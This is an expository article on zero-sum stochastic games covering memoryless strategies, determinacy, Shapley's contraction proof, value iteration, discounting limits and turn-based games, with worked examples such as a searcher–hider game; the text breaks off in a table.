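# Memoryless strategies and determinacy in finite stochastic games, and their extension to games with recursion

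## Finite stochastic games, strategies and values

In a stochastic game, two players move from state to state in stages. At each stage the players pick actions, which together with chance determine the next state. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953. Computer scientists later used it to represent a controller that must behave correctly whatever its environment does, with the controller and the environment as the two players. In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, so one player, called the maximiser, wants a high payoff and the other, the minimiser, wants a low one.

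A player in a stochastic game can base each choice on the whole history of play. In many of these games, a player who looks only at the present state can do just as well, but in some others, a player who ignores the history loses nearly everything. Much of the theory is about telling these cases apart, first for finite games and then for games whose states carry a call stack, the list of unfinished procedure calls that a running program keeps.

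### The model, and a house with two rooms

A finite game has a finite set $S$ of states and finite sets $A$ and $B$ of actions for the maximiser and the minimiser. Each state $s$ and pair of actions $a, b$ has a probability distribution $\delta(s,a,b)$ over the next state. A payoff function $\varphi$ assigns a number to every play, which is an infinite sequence of states and actions. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026) define the model this way in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*.

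At each stage, both players see the current state, choose their actions simultaneously, and learn what the other chose, and then chance draws the next state (Renault 2019, *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*). Sorin, in *Classification and Basic Tools*, attributes the simple recursive structure of these games to the fact that both players always know the current state. Most of what follows would not hold if a player could not see the state.

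A small game illustrates the definitions. A searcher (the maximiser) and a hider (the minimiser) are in a house with an attic and a cellar. Each picks a room without seeing the other's pick. If they pick different rooms, the hider escapes for good. If they both pick the attic, the searcher finds the hider. If they both pick the cellar, which is dark, the searcher finds the hider with probability 1/2, and otherwise they play the round again.

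| | Hider picks attic | Hider picks cellar |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher picks attic | Found | Escaped |
| Searcher picks cellar | Escaped | Found with probability 1/2, otherwise House again |

There are three states: House, Found and Escaped. Found and Escaped are absorbing, which means that play never leaves them.

This game is concurrent because both players choose at the same time. In a turn-based game, at most one player has a choice in each state. *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger, 2012) splits the states of a turn-based game into those where player 1 picks the successor, those where player 2 does, and those where chance does. A turn-based game is a concurrent game in which any idle player has a single action, so a theorem about all concurrent games also covers turn-based ones, but theorems about turn-based games often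 fail for concurrent ones.

The house example shows how much this difference affects the value. If the hider moves first, in full view, the searcher follows every time and finds the hider with probability 1, since a hider who keeps running to the cellar survives $n$ rounds with probability $2^{-n}$. If the searcher moves first, the hider goes into the other room and escapes with probability 1. The value of the concurrent game is between 0 and 1, and finding it takes some work.

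### What a play is worth

Seven payoffs come up again and again in this theory.

| Payoff | What a play is worth | In the house |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | $(1-\lambda)\sum_{t\ge 0}\lambda^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at stage $t$ and the discount factor $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 | If Found pays 1 per stage, entering it at stage $t$ is worth $\lambda^t$ |
| Reachability | 1 if play ever visits a target set, otherwise 0 | The target is Found |
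| Safety | 1 if play never leaves a set of safe states, otherwise 0 | The hider's view: House and Escaped are safe |
| Terminal reward | A number that depends on which absorbing state play enters, and 0 if it never enters one | Found pays 1, Escaped pays −1 |
| Mean payoff | The long-run average of the rewards $r_t$ | With 1 per stage in Found, a find is worth 1, however late |
| Büchi | 1 if play visits a target set infinitely often, otherwise 0 | If a new round followed every find and every escape: infinitely many finds |
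| Parity | Every state carries a whole number, and the play is worth 1 if the smallest number that recurs infinitely often is even, otherwise 0 | In the endless version, with 0 on Found and 1 elsewhere: the Büchi payoff again |

Conventions for discounting and parity differ between sources. Asadi and Chatterjee put the weight $\lambda$ on the future, so a patient player has $\lambda$ close to 1. Renault and Sorin put it on the present, so a patient player has $\lambda$ close to 0. The table follows Asadi and Chatterjee's convention. For parity, *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (2011) uses the smallest recurring number to decide the winner, while Hugo Gimbert's lecture slides *Stochastic Games* (2011) use the largest. Neither choice makes a substantive difference.

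The running average of the rewards may not converge, so Asadi and Chatterjee define the long-run average as the lower limit of the running averages. They note that using the upper limit would not change the values of the games.

Several of these payoffs are special cases of others. *The Value 1 Problem Under Finite-memory Strategies for Concurrent Mean-payoff Games* (2014) notes that a reachability game becomes a mean-payoff game if the target is made absorbing and the reward is 1 per stage there and 0 everywhere else. Games with terminal rewards can be turned into mean-payoff games in the same way. A reachability game for one player is a safety game for the opponent, who wins exactly when the target is never reached.

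### Strategies, from total recall to none

A strategy gives a probability distribution over the player's actions for every history, meaning the sequence of states and actions so far. A strategy is pure if it always puts all the probability on one action, and randomised otherwise. The most general strategies are history-dependent, which means they can use the entire history.

*Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (Randour, 2025) represents a finite-memory strategy by a Mealy machine, which has a finite set of memory states, a rule that picks the action from the memory state and the current game state, and a rule that updates the memory after each move. A strategy whose machine has a single memory state is memoryless, meaning that it depends only on the current game state. Many authors call such strategies stationary, and Gimbert calls them positional when they are also pure.

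Markov strategies, which depend on the current state and the stage number, do not fit neatly into this ranking. They keep almost no information about the past but need infinitely many memory states, because the stage number grows without bound.

A player has finitely many pure memoryless strategies, so a proof or an algorithm can go through all of them. The searcher has two, "always attic" and "always cellar". A player with $m$ actions in each of $n$ states has $m^n$, which may be huge but is still finite, whereas randomised memoryless strategies form a continuum.

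A player can randomise either by tossing coins afresh at every stage or by tossing them once at the start to choose a pure plan and then following it. Since both players remember what they did and saw, the two methods are equivalent by a theorem of Harold Kuhn, as Sorin explains. Whatever a player can achieve against any opponent with one method, they can also achieve with the other. The equivalence fails when players are restricted to memoryless strategies, as the house example will show.

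### Value, and three claims that are easy to run together

A start state $s$, a strategy $\sigma$ for the maximiser and a strategy $\tau$ for the minimiser determine a probability distribution over plays, and with it an expected payoff $\mathbb{E}_s^{\sigma,\tau}[\varphi]$. When the payoff is always 0 or 1 this is simply the probability of getting 1. Now suppose the maximiser has to commit to a strategy first and the minimiser answers it. The best the maximiser can secure is the sup inf on the left. If the minimiser commits first, the result is the inf sup on the right:

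$$\sup_\sigma \inf_\tau \mathbb{E}_s^{\sigma,\tau}[\varphi] \;\le\; \inf_\tau \sup_\sigma \mathbb{E}_s^{\sigma,\tau}[\varphi].$$

The inequality always holds, because a player who answers a known plan does at least as well as one whose own plan is known. If the two sides are equal, the game is determined, and their common value is the value of the game at $s$. Equality can fail when the players may use only some of their strategies. If only pure strategies are allowed in the house example, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1, for the same reason that going first was so bad in the turn-based versions.

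An optimal strategy for the maximiser guarantees at least the value against every strategy of the minimiser. For ε > 0, an ε-optimal strategy guarantees at least the value minus ε. The minimiser's definitions are symmetric. Optimal and ε-optimal strategies must both give their guarantee from every state and against every opposing strategy. A theorem that a memoryless strategy is optimal is therefore strong, because the guarantee holds even against opponents with unlimited memory.

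A game can have a value even if a player has no optimal strategy, and a player can have an optimal strategy even if no memoryless strategy is optimal.

A game can have a value even when one player has no optimal strategy. Suppose the cellar is pitch dark, so that the round restarts whenever both players pick it, and the hider is now the maximiser, trying to make escape as likely as possible. The hider can guarantee any probability of escape below 1, so the value is 1, but no strategy guarantees 1 itself. The textbook *Games on Graphs* (2023), by Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, calls this the snowball game and credits Hugh Everett with using it in 1957 to make the same point.

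Even when an optimal strategy exists, it may need memory. Randour gives a one-player example in which the player can go from a central vertex to either of two places before coming back, and wants to visit both infinitely often. A pure memoryless strategy always chooses the same place, so it fails. With one bit of memory, the player can alternate between the two and win. Tossing a coin at each visit to the centre also wins with probability 1, so randomness can sometimes replace memory.

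A player sometimes needs infinite memory even to get close to a game's value. Bertrand and colleagues describe a three-state mean-payoff game, the Big Match, whose value is 1/2 but in which no finite-memory strategy guarantees the maximiser more than 0.

### Matrix games and the 2×2 formula

The oldest theorem of this kind, proved by John von Neumann in 1928, concerns matrix games, which last one stage. The maximiser picks a row $i$, the minimiser picks a column $j$, and the minimiser pays the maximiser $z_{ij}$. Von Neumann showed that if the players may randomise, every finite matrix game has a value $v$ and both players have optimal strategies. The maximiser has a distribution $x$ over the rows that guarantees an expected payoff of at least $v$ against every column, and the minimiser has a distribution $y$ over the columns that keeps the expected payoff to at most $v$ against every row.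 The trouble described above can therefore arise only when play may go on forever.

*Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020) gives a linear program for finding $v$: maximise $v$ subject to $\sum_i x_i z_{ij} \ge v$ for every column $j$, where the $x_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1. If the entries are rational, so is the value. Raising an entry never lowers the value, and adding a constant $c$ to every entry adds $c$ to the value. So if no entry changes by more than $c$, neither does the value.

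Take a 2×2 matrix with positive numbers $a$ and $d$ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & 0 \\ 0 & d \end{pmatrix}$$

Let the maximiser play the first row with probability $p$. Against the first column this earns $pa$, and against the second column $(1-p)d$. The first quantity rises with $p$ and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they cross. Setting $pa = (1-p)d$ gives

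$$p = \frac{d}{a+d}, \qquad \text{value} = \frac{ad}{a+d}.$$

The matrix is symmetric, so the minimiser plays the first column with the same probability, and the expected payoff is $ad/(a+d)$ whichever row the maximiser picks. With $a=3$ and $d=1$ the value is 3/4. The maximiser plays the row with the big prize only a quarter of the time, because the minimiser also knows where that prize is and would respond to a higher probability by playing the other column.

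By the formula, if $a=1$ and $d$ is one millionth, the maximiser should play the first row with probability about one millionth. Tiny entries can therefore force tiny probabilities, and in a stochastic game an entry can be tiny because it is the value of another state.

Now back to the house. Suppose the game has a value $v$ at House. Someone who starts a round there is in effect playing a matrix game with 1 for a find and 0 for an escape. Two players in the cellar produce a find half of the time and a fresh start, worth $v$, the other half. So $a=1$ and $d=(1+v)/2$, and the formula gives

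$$v = \frac{ad}{a+d} = \frac{1+v}{3+v}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad v^2+2v-1=0.$$

The positive solution is $v=\sqrt2-1$, about 0.414. Both players should pick the attic with probability $d/(a+d)$, which also equals $\sqrt2-1$. The value is irrational even though every probability in the description of the game is a simple fraction, which cannot happen in a matrix game.

This is not a complete proof, because we assumed that a value exists and looked only one round ahead. The hider might do better with a strategy that uses the whole history of near misses in the cellar.

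### When one player forgets, the other may too

The repair is a fact that most proofs in this area use. Suppose the maximiser commits to a memoryless strategy $\sigma$. Then the minimiser is alone with chance. In state $s$ the minimiser's action $b$ leads to state $s'$ with probability

$$\delta_\sigma(s,b)(s') = \sum_{a\in A}\sigma(s)(a)\,\delta(s,a,b)(s').$$

This is a Markov decision process, a stochastic game in which only one player has choices, and it has the same finite set of states as the original game. For every payoff in the table above, the player in a finite Markov decision process has an optimal strategy that is pure and memoryless. Every memoryless strategy therefore has a best reply that is pure and memoryless.

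Suppose that in the house game the searcher picks the attic with probability $p=\sqrt2-1$ in every round. The hider has only two replies worth checking, the pure memoryless ones, because no other plan does better than the best of these. "Always attic" leads to a find with probability $p$, about 0.414. "Always cellar" leads to a find with probability $x$, where $x=(1-p)(\tfrac12+\tfrac12x)$, which also gives $x=\sqrt2-1$. The searcher therefore guarantees a find with probability at least $\sqrt2-1$. The same calculation with the roles exchanged shows that the hider can hold the searcher to $\sqrt2-1$. So the game has value $\sqrt2-1$, and both players have optimal memoryless strategies.

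Why is the fact true? The discounted case is the easiest. With one player left, the values of the states satisfy

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,r(s,a)+\lambda\sum_{s'}\delta(s,a)(s')\,v(s')\Big],$$

with a minimum in place of the maximum if the lone player is the minimiser. There is no reason to randomise when nobody is trying to guess the choice, since an average of several numbers never exceeds the largest of them. A player who takes the maximising action in each state, every time, collects exactly $v$.

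For the mean payoff, Renault gives an argument that goes back to David Blackwell in 1962. The discounted payoff of a pure memoryless strategy $f$ solves a system of linear equations whose coefficients are polynomials in $\lambda$, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in $\lambda$. Two different functions of this kind can cross only finitely many times. Since there are finitely many strategies $f$, their ranking stops changing beyond some $\lambda_0 < 1$, and a single $f$ is optimal for every discount factor between $\lambda_0$ and 1. The same $f$ is optimal for the long-run average. The result also covers reachability and terminal rewards, which can be written as mean payoffs, and safety, which is reachability with the lone player trying to avoid the target.

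Büchi and parity payoffs depend on which states recur forever. Chatterjee and colleagues use end components, which are sets of states where the lone player can stay forever while visiting every state in the set infinitely often. Whatever the player does, the states that recur forever form an end component with probability 1. The player therefore tries to reach a good end component with the highest possible probability, which is a reachability problem, and then keeps returning to its lowest-numbered state.

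Outside the discounted case, an action that looks best one step ahead need not belong to an optimal memoryless strategy. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example with a state where one move leads to a fair coin toss for the target, and another leads to a side state from which play always returns. Both moves have value 1/2, because the player can still take the coin toss after returning. But a player who takes the detour every time never tosses the coin and reaches the target with probability 0. The optimal pure memoryless strategy is to choose the coin toss.

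It also matters that the committed strategy is memoryless. Consider a searcher who tosses a biased coin once, at the start, and then picks the attic forever with probability 0.4 or the cellar forever with probability 0.6. If the players meet in the cellar and the hider gets away, the hider knows that the searcher will always pick the cellar. The hider's best reply is therefore to choose the cellar first and the attic in every later round, and the searcher then succeeds with probability $0.6\times\tfrac12=0.3$. No memoryless reply brings this probability below about 0.385. Even with the best possible coin, a searcher who tosses only once guarantees just 1/3, against 0.414 for one who tosses afresh each round. So a random choice among memoryless strategies is not itself a memoryless strategy, and Kuhn's equivalence does not carry over to memoryless strategies.

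If the first player uses a finite-memory strategy, the opponent again faces a finite Markov decision process, whose states combine the game state with the first player's memory state. The opponent's best reply therefore needs to keep track of only those two things. With infinite memory the process becomes infinite, and the fact about finite processes no longer applies.

For a maximiser confined to memoryless strategies, then, the minimiser's infinite choice of replies shrinks to a finite list. What the maximiser can secure under that restriction is

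$$\sup_{\sigma\ \text{memoryless}}\ \ \min_{\tau\ \text{pure memoryless}}\ \mathbb{E}_s^{\sigma,\tau}[\varphi].$$

The best-reply fact does not imply that this number equals the value of the game. They are equal in the house example, but in the Big Match this number is 0 and the value is 1/2.

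## Contraction proofs: discounted games

A discounted game has a value, and both players have memoryless strategies that are optimal against every opponent, so a gap like the one in the Big Match cannot occur. Shapley proved this in his 1953 paper for a model in which play may stop after any stage, with no discounting.

### Games that may stop at any stage

When the players choose actions $a$ and $b$ in state $s$, the minimiser pays the maximiser $r(s,a,b)$. Play then stops with probability $q(s,a,b)$ and moves to each state $s'$ with probability $\delta(s,a,b)(s')$, so the transition probabilities now sum to $1-q(s,a,b)$. Shapley assumed that $q(s,a,b)$ is positive for every state and every pair of actions. The payoff is the undiscounted sum of the stage payoffs.

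Since the game is finite, there is a smallest stopping probability $q>0$. Whatever the players do, the chance that play survives $t$ stages is at most $(1-q)^t$. If no stage payoff is larger than $M$ in size, the expected total is therefore at most

$$M+(1-q)M+(1-q)^2M+\dots=\frac{M}{q},$$

a bound that Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, derives at the start of an account of the 1953 proof.

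The house game, with a payment of 1 for a find, is a stopping game with $q=1/2$, because play continues only after a near miss in the cellar. The snowball game is not a stopping game, because a meeting in the cellar always restarts the round.

Discounting is a special case of stopping, with $q=1-\lambda$. Given a game that never stops, with discount factor $\lambda$, we multiply every reward by $1-\lambda$ and end the game with probability $1-\lambda$ after each stage. Stage $t$ then takes place with probability $\lambda^t$, so the expected sum of the payoffs is the expectation of $(1-\lambda)\sum_t\lambda^t r_t$, which is the discounted payoff.

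The translation also works the other way if the discount factor may vary. Vrieze (1987), in *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces*, treats a stopping game as a discounted game whose interest rate depends on the state and the actions. An interest rate of $\alpha$ corresponds to a discount factor of $1/(1+\alpha)$, so a probability of 1/2 that play continues after a stage corresponds to an interest rate of 100% at that stage.

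### The Shapley operator

Suppose the players knew what each state would be worth from the next stage on, and wrote these numbers in a vector $u$, with one entry $u(s)$ per state. The stage in front of them would then be an ordinary matrix game. Call it $G_s(u)$. Its entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the stage payoff plus the expected continuation value:

$$r(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}\delta(s,a,b)(s')\,u(s').$$

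By von Neumann's theorem this matrix game has a value. The Shapley operator $T$ replaces each number $u(s)$ by that value:

$$(Tu)(s)=\operatorname{val}\,G_s(u).$$

Given a guess at the states' values tomorrow, $T$ computes their values today. A state's value is the same on both days, so the true values should be a fixed point, $Tv=v$. The proof has to show that $T$ has exactly one fixed point and that this fixed point is the value of the infinite game.

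### One fixed point

Take two guesses $u$ and $w$, and let $\|u-w\|$ be the largest difference between them in any state. The stage payoffs in $G_s(u)$ and $G_s(w)$ are the same, so corresponding entries differ by

$$\Big|\sum_{s'}\delta(s,a,b)(s')\,\big(u(s')-w(s')\big)\Big|\;\le\;(1-q)\,\|u-w\|,$$

because the probabilities of continuing add up to at most $1-q$. The value of a matrix game never moves by more than its most changed entry. Hence

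$$\|Tu-Tw\|\;\le\;(1-q)\,\|u-w\|.$$

A map that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor below 1 is a contraction. In the discounted case the factor is $\lambda$.

Let $u_0$ be any vector and let $u_{n+1}=Tu_n$. Each step $u_{n+1}-u_n$ is at most $1-q$ times as long as the one before, so the steps have finite total length and the sequence converges to some $v$. Since $T$ is continuous, $Tv=v$. If $w$ is another fixed point, then $\|v-w\|=\|Tv-Tw\|\le(1-q)\|v-w\|$, which is possible only if $v=w$. This argument is known as Banach's fixed-point theorem.

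In *Discounted Stochastic Games*, Sorin derives the same inequality from two simpler properties. Raising the guess never lowers $Tu$, and raising it by a constant $c$ in every state raises $Tu$ by at most $c$ (in a stopping game, by at most $(1-q)c$). The first half of the proof uses few other facts about games. When play never stops, adding $c$ to the guess adds exactly $c$ to $Tu$. According to *Definable zero-sum stochastic games* (2013), every order-preserving map on $\mathbb{R}^d$ with this property is the Shapley operator of some stochastic game, though perhaps one with infinitely many actions.

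### The fixed point is the value

So far $v$ is only the solution of a system of equations. The players face infinitely many stages, and the minimiser may use a strategy that depends on the whole history of play.

For each state $s$, let $x_s$ be an optimal mixed action of the maximiser in the matrix game $G_s(v)$, whose value is $v(s)$. The maximiser plays $x_s$ whenever play is in state $s$, which is a memoryless strategy. Let the minimiser use any strategy at all. After any history that ends in state $s_t$, the minimiser's next choice is some mixture of columns, and $x_s$ earns at least $v(s)$ against every column. So

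$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_t+v(s_{t+1})\,\big|\,\text{history}\,\big]\;\ge\;v(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the payoff at stage $t$, and both $r_t$ and $v$ count as 0 once play has stopped. Take expectations and add up the inequalities for the first $n$ stages. Every $v$-term in the middle appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}r_t\Big]\;\ge\;v(s_0)-\mathbb{E}\big[v(s_n)\big].$$

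Play continues for $n$ stages with probability at most $(1-q)^n$, so the leftover term $\mathbb{E}[v(s_n)]$ tends to 0. The maximiser's expected total is therefore at least $v(s_0)$. By the same argument, the minimiser's optimal mixed actions in the same matrix games keep the expected total at most $v(s_0)$. The game therefore has value $v$, and both memoryless strategies are optimal.

Memory does not help the minimiser, because the inequality holds after every history. Vrieze's proof of the same result is slightly longer. He first compares memoryless strategies only with each other, and then uses the fact from the previous section that a memoryless strategy always has a memoryless best reply. Sorin's proof, given here in the notation of stopping games, does not need this fact.

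*Ordered field property for zero-sum stochastic games* (2017) notes that any choice of optimal actions, one in each matrix game, forms an optimal strategy for the whole game. If a player instead uses nearly optimal mixed actions that lose at most ε per stage, the loss over the whole game is at most $\varepsilon/q$, because play lasts at most $1/q$ stages on average.

The model lets the players see each other's past actions, but they don't need to as long as both see the current state.

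### An example with an irrational value

Consider a game with one state and two actions for each player. If both choose action 1, the maximiser gets 1 and play continues with probability 1/2. If both choose action 2, the maximiser gets 1 and play stops. If they choose differently, the maximiser gets nothing and play stops. The matrix game at the fixed point is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1+\tfrac{v}{2} & 0\\[2pt] 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

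and the formula $ad/(a+d)$ for such matrices gives

$$v=\frac{1+v/2}{2+v/2},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad v^2+3v-2=0.$$

The positive solution is $v=(\sqrt{17}-3)/2$, about 0.562. The contraction argument excludes the quadratic's negative solution, about −3.56, because this matrix game has value $ad/(a+d)$ only while $a$ is positive. At $v=-3.56$ the top-left entry is negative, and the game has value 0.

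Each player chooses action 1 with probability $1/(2+v/2)$, about 0.438. If the maximiser does this at every stage and the minimiser always plays action 2, the maximiser's expected payoff is $1-0.438=0.562$. If the minimiser always plays action 1 instead, the expected payoff $x$ satisfies $x=0.438\,(1+x/2)$, so again $x=0.562$.

As in the house game, the rules use fractions, but the value and probabilities are irrational. Vrieze gives another example, with a discount factor of 4/5. No algorithm can output such a value exactly as a fraction, and the complexity of computing it is a separate topic.

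Some classes of discounted games have a rational value whenever the data, including the discount factor, are rational. One is the class of one-player-control games, in which both players' actions affect the payoffs but only one player's actions affect where play goes next. Vrieze credits Parthasarathy and Raghavan with showing in 1981 that a linear program solves these games when payoffs are discounted.

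### Value iteration

The contraction also provides an algorithm, value iteration, which starts with any guess and applies $T$ repeatedly until the numbers settle. If the guess is 0 in every state, the $n$-th iterate is the value of the game in which play ends after at most $n$ stages. The iterates in the example are as follows.

| Stages left | Value | Probability of action 1 now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no choice to make |
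| 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5/9 ≈ 0.556 | 0.444 |
| 3 | 23/41 ≈ 0.561 | 0.439 |
| No limit | 0.562 | 0.438 |

The last column shows why optimal play can be memoryless. When the number of stages is fixed, the best probabilities depend on how many stages remain, so players must keep track of the stage to play optimally. Renault states that in all such games the players have optimal Markov strategies, which depend only on the current state and stage. When there is no fixed end, the players face the same future each time play returns to a state, so they don't need to track the stage.

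The error in the table shrinks about tenfold per step, although the theorem guarantees only a factor of 1/2, because its bound must hold for the worst pair of actions. Under optimal play, the players both choose action 1 in only 19% of stages, and play then continues with probability 1/2, so the chance of another stage is just under 10%.

A cautious user can bound the error without knowing $v$. From the contraction inequality,

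$$\|v-u_n\|\;\le\;\frac{\|u_{n+1}-u_n\|}{q}.$$

In the example, the step from 5/9 to 23/41 has length 0.0054, so 5/9 is within 0.011 of the value. The true error is 0.006.

For discounted games with rewards between 0 and 1, starting from 0, the error after $n$ rounds is at most $\lambda^n$. Guaranteeing an error below 0.001 this way takes 66 rounds when $\lambda=0.9$, 688 when $\lambda=0.99$ and 6,905 when $\lambda=0.999$.

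### Turn-based games need no randomness

In a turn-based game at least one player is idle in each state, so every matrix game $G_s(v)$ has a single row or a single column. The maximiser picks the largest entry of a single column, and the minimiser picks the smallest entry of a single row. Neither gains by randomising, so by Shapley's theorem both players have optimal strategies that are pure as well as memoryless. Even in a concurrent game, a player never needs to randomise in a state where the other player is idle.

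This is also why discounted turn-based games with rational data have rational values. Once both players fix pure memoryless strategies, the payoffs solve a system of linear equations with rational coefficients.

### A formula for one state at a time

Shapley's equations tie all the states together, because the value of each state depends on the values of its successors. *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (Attia and Oliu-Barton, 2019) gave the first equation for the value of one state alone, more than sixty years after Shapley published his equations.

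Suppose the game has $n$ states, and the players fix pure memoryless strategies $\mathbf{i}$ and $\mathbf{j}$. Let $Q$ be the resulting $n\times n$ matrix of transition probabilities and $g$ the vector of rewards. The vector $\gamma$ of discounted payoffs satisfies

$$(I-\lambda Q)\,\gamma=(1-\lambda)\,g,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. By Cramer's rule, the payoff from state $k$ is a ratio of two determinants, $d^k(\mathbf{i},\mathbf{j})/d^0(\mathbf{i},\mathbf{j})$. The denominator is the determinant of $I-\lambda Q$. The numerator is the determinant of the same matrix after $(1-\lambda)g$ has replaced column $k$.

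The value of the game can differ from the value of the matrix of these ratios, which has a row for each pure memoryless strategy of the maximiser and a column for each one of the minimiser. In the house game this matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, since two players who both stay in the cellar forever end in a find with probability 1. The value of the matrix is 1/2, but the value of the game is $\sqrt2-1$. They differ because the matrix describes players who randomise only once, at the start.

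Attia and Oliu-Barton's way round this is to get rid of the fraction. For a number $z$, they define the matrix

$$W^k(z)[\mathbf{i},\mathbf{j}]=d^k(\mathbf{i},\mathbf{j})-z\,d^0(\mathbf{i},\mathbf{j}),$$

and they prove that the value of state $k$ is the only $z$ for which $\operatorname{val}W^k(z)=0$.

The house game shows it working. As this is a stopping game with one state, $d^0$ is the probability that play stops and $d^k$ is the expected stage payoff:

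$$W(z)=\begin{pmatrix}1-z & -z\\[2pt] -z & \tfrac{1-z}{2}\end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding $z$ to every entry gives a matrix with 1 and $(1+z)/2$ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so $\operatorname{val}W(z)=\frac{1+z}{3+z}-z$. This is zero exactly when $z=\sqrt2-1$.

Row $\ell$ of the matrix $I-\lambda Q$ depends only on what the players do in state $\ell$, so if a player randomises independently in each state, the average of the determinants is the determinant of the averaged matrix. The same is true of the numerator, but not of the ratio of the two determinants. If the maximiser uses an optimal memoryless strategy, which exists by Shapley's theorem, the payoff from $k$ is at least the value $v^k$ against every $\mathbf{j}$. Multiplying by the positive denominator gives $d^k-v^k d^0\ge0$ in every column, so $\operatorname{val}W^k(v^k)\ge0$. The minimiser's optimal strategy gives the opposite inequality.

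The solution is unique. Since $d^0$ is always at least $(1-\lambda)^n$, raising $z$ by $c$ lowers every entry of the matrix by at least $c(1-\lambda)^n$, so the value of $W^k(z)$ strictly decreases in $z$. This suggests a binary search, in which $z$ is too low if $\operatorname{val}W^k(z)$ is positive and too high if it is negative. The difficulty is the size of the matrix, which has more than a million rows and as many columns for a game with 20 states and two actions per player in each.

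The formula does not replace Shapley's theorem, since the proof uses the optimal memoryless strategies that Shapley found.

### What happens as discounting vanishes

The contraction factor of a discounted game is $\lambda$, which tends to 1 as the players become more patient. At $\lambda=1$ the operator still never increases distances but need not shrink them, so both halves of the proof fail.

Uniqueness goes first. *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* has an example with one live state. If the players' choices match, the maximiser collects some amount between 0 and 1 and play stays where it is. If they do not match, play is absorbed, with a payoff of 0 forever in one case and 1 forever in the other. When the present stage carries no weight, the equation for the value $c$ of the live state is

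$$c=\operatorname{val}\begin{pmatrix}c&0\\1&c\end{pmatrix}.$$

The equation does not determine the value, because every $c$ between 0 and 1 solves it. The maximiser does best with the bottom row, the minimiser responds with the right-hand column, and the result is $c$ again.

The leftover term $\mathbb{E}[v(s_n)]$ causes the other problem. With discounting, it vanished because play became less likely to continue, or because later payoffs counted for less. Without discounting, it can stay the same size forever. For instance, the player who keeps taking the detour instead of tossing the coin is always in a position with value 1/2 but never collects anything.

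The snowball game shows how discounted strategies can lead nowhere in the limit. Let the hider be the maximiser, and let an escape at stage $t$ be worth $\lambda^t$. Renault computes the value of this game, which in the present notation is

$$v=\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{1-\lambda}}.$$

The hider's optimal probability of picking the attic is $\sqrt{1-\lambda}/(1+\sqrt{1-\lambda})$. This probability is 1/11 for $\lambda=0.99$, where the value is 10/11, and 1/101 for $\lambda=0.9999$, where the value is 100/101. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the values approach 1, the value of the undiscounted game. The strategies approach "always cellar", but a hider who plays that never escapes from a searcher who also stays in the cellar.

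Shapley's proof thus leaves open whether an undiscounted game has a value. In *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* (1966), Hoffman and Karp studied games in which play never terminates. Bewley and Kohlberg proved in *The Asymptotic Theory of Stochastic Games* (1976) that discounted values always converge as discounting vanishes. This convergence does not provide a strategy for the undiscounted game, as the hider's case shows.

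## Reduction to one player: turn-based games

The hider's discounted strategies do not converge to an optimal strategy because they rely on a random choice whose probability shrinks to 0. Neither player needs to randomise in a finite turn-based game, so this difficulty disappears. Both have pure memoryless optimal strategies for the discounted, mean, reachability and parity payoffs. Shapley's theorem gives the discounted case. The others follow either by letting the discounting vanish or from theorems about one-player games.

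### A theorem with a troubled history

Dean Gillette introduced the mean payoff in 1957 and stated the theorem for turn-based games, but his proof was wrong. Cyrus Derman proved the one-player case in 1962, and Thomas Liggett and Steven Lippman published a repair of Gillette's proof in 1969. Gimbert and Kelmendi (2014), in *Two-Player Perfect-Information Shift-Invariant Submixing Stochastic Games Are Half-Positional*, treat that repair as final. In his 2011 slides, however, Gimbert writes that the repair also used a wrong argument and that Bewley and Kohlberg proved the theorem in 1978.

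According to Gimbert, Gillette relied on a false Tauberian theorem, one that infers the behaviour of running averages from the behaviour of discounted sums. Suppose the rewards come in blocks, each twice as long as the one before, and the blocks alternate between all 1s and all 0s. The running average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. The discounted payoff averages over many blocks, and for $\lambda$ close to 1 it stays within 0.003 of 1/2. So a strategy may secure about 1/2 for every discount factor near 1 while the lower limit of the running averages is only 1/3. An opponent with memory can produce such sequences.

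Results for the other payoffs came later. Anne Condon treated turn-based reachability games in 1992, under the name "simple stochastic games". McIver and Morgan published a proof for parity in 2002. In 2004, Chatterjee, Jurdziński and Henzinger published another, and so did Zielonka.

### Letting the discounting vanish

Let $\sigma$ and $\tau$ be pure memoryless strategies for the two players, and let $P$ be the resulting transition matrix and $r$ the reward vector. As before, the discounted payoff $\gamma_\lambda(\sigma,\tau)$ from each state is a ratio of two polynomials in $\lambda$. Vrieze, in *Stochastic Games and Stationary Strategies*, writes the mean payoff as $\gamma(\sigma,\tau)=Q\,r$, where $Q$ is the limit of the average of $I,P,P^2,\dots,P^N$ as $N\to\infty$, and shows that $\gamma_\lambda$ tends to $\gamma$ as $\lambda$ tends to 1.

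Suppose a game has two non-absorbing states, X and Y, with payoffs going from the minimiser to the maximiser. In X, the maximiser can either take a payoff of 3 once and 0 at every later stage, or move to Y with a payoff of 0. In Y, the minimiser can either accept a payoff of 1 at every stage forever, or return to X with a payoff of 1.

| Maximiser in X | Minimiser in Y | Discounted payoff from X | At λ = 0.5 | At λ = 0.9 | Mean payoff |
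|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in | Either | $3(1-\lambda)$ | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Move on | Settle | $\lambda$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Move on | Send back | $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ | 0.333 | 0.474 | 0.5 |

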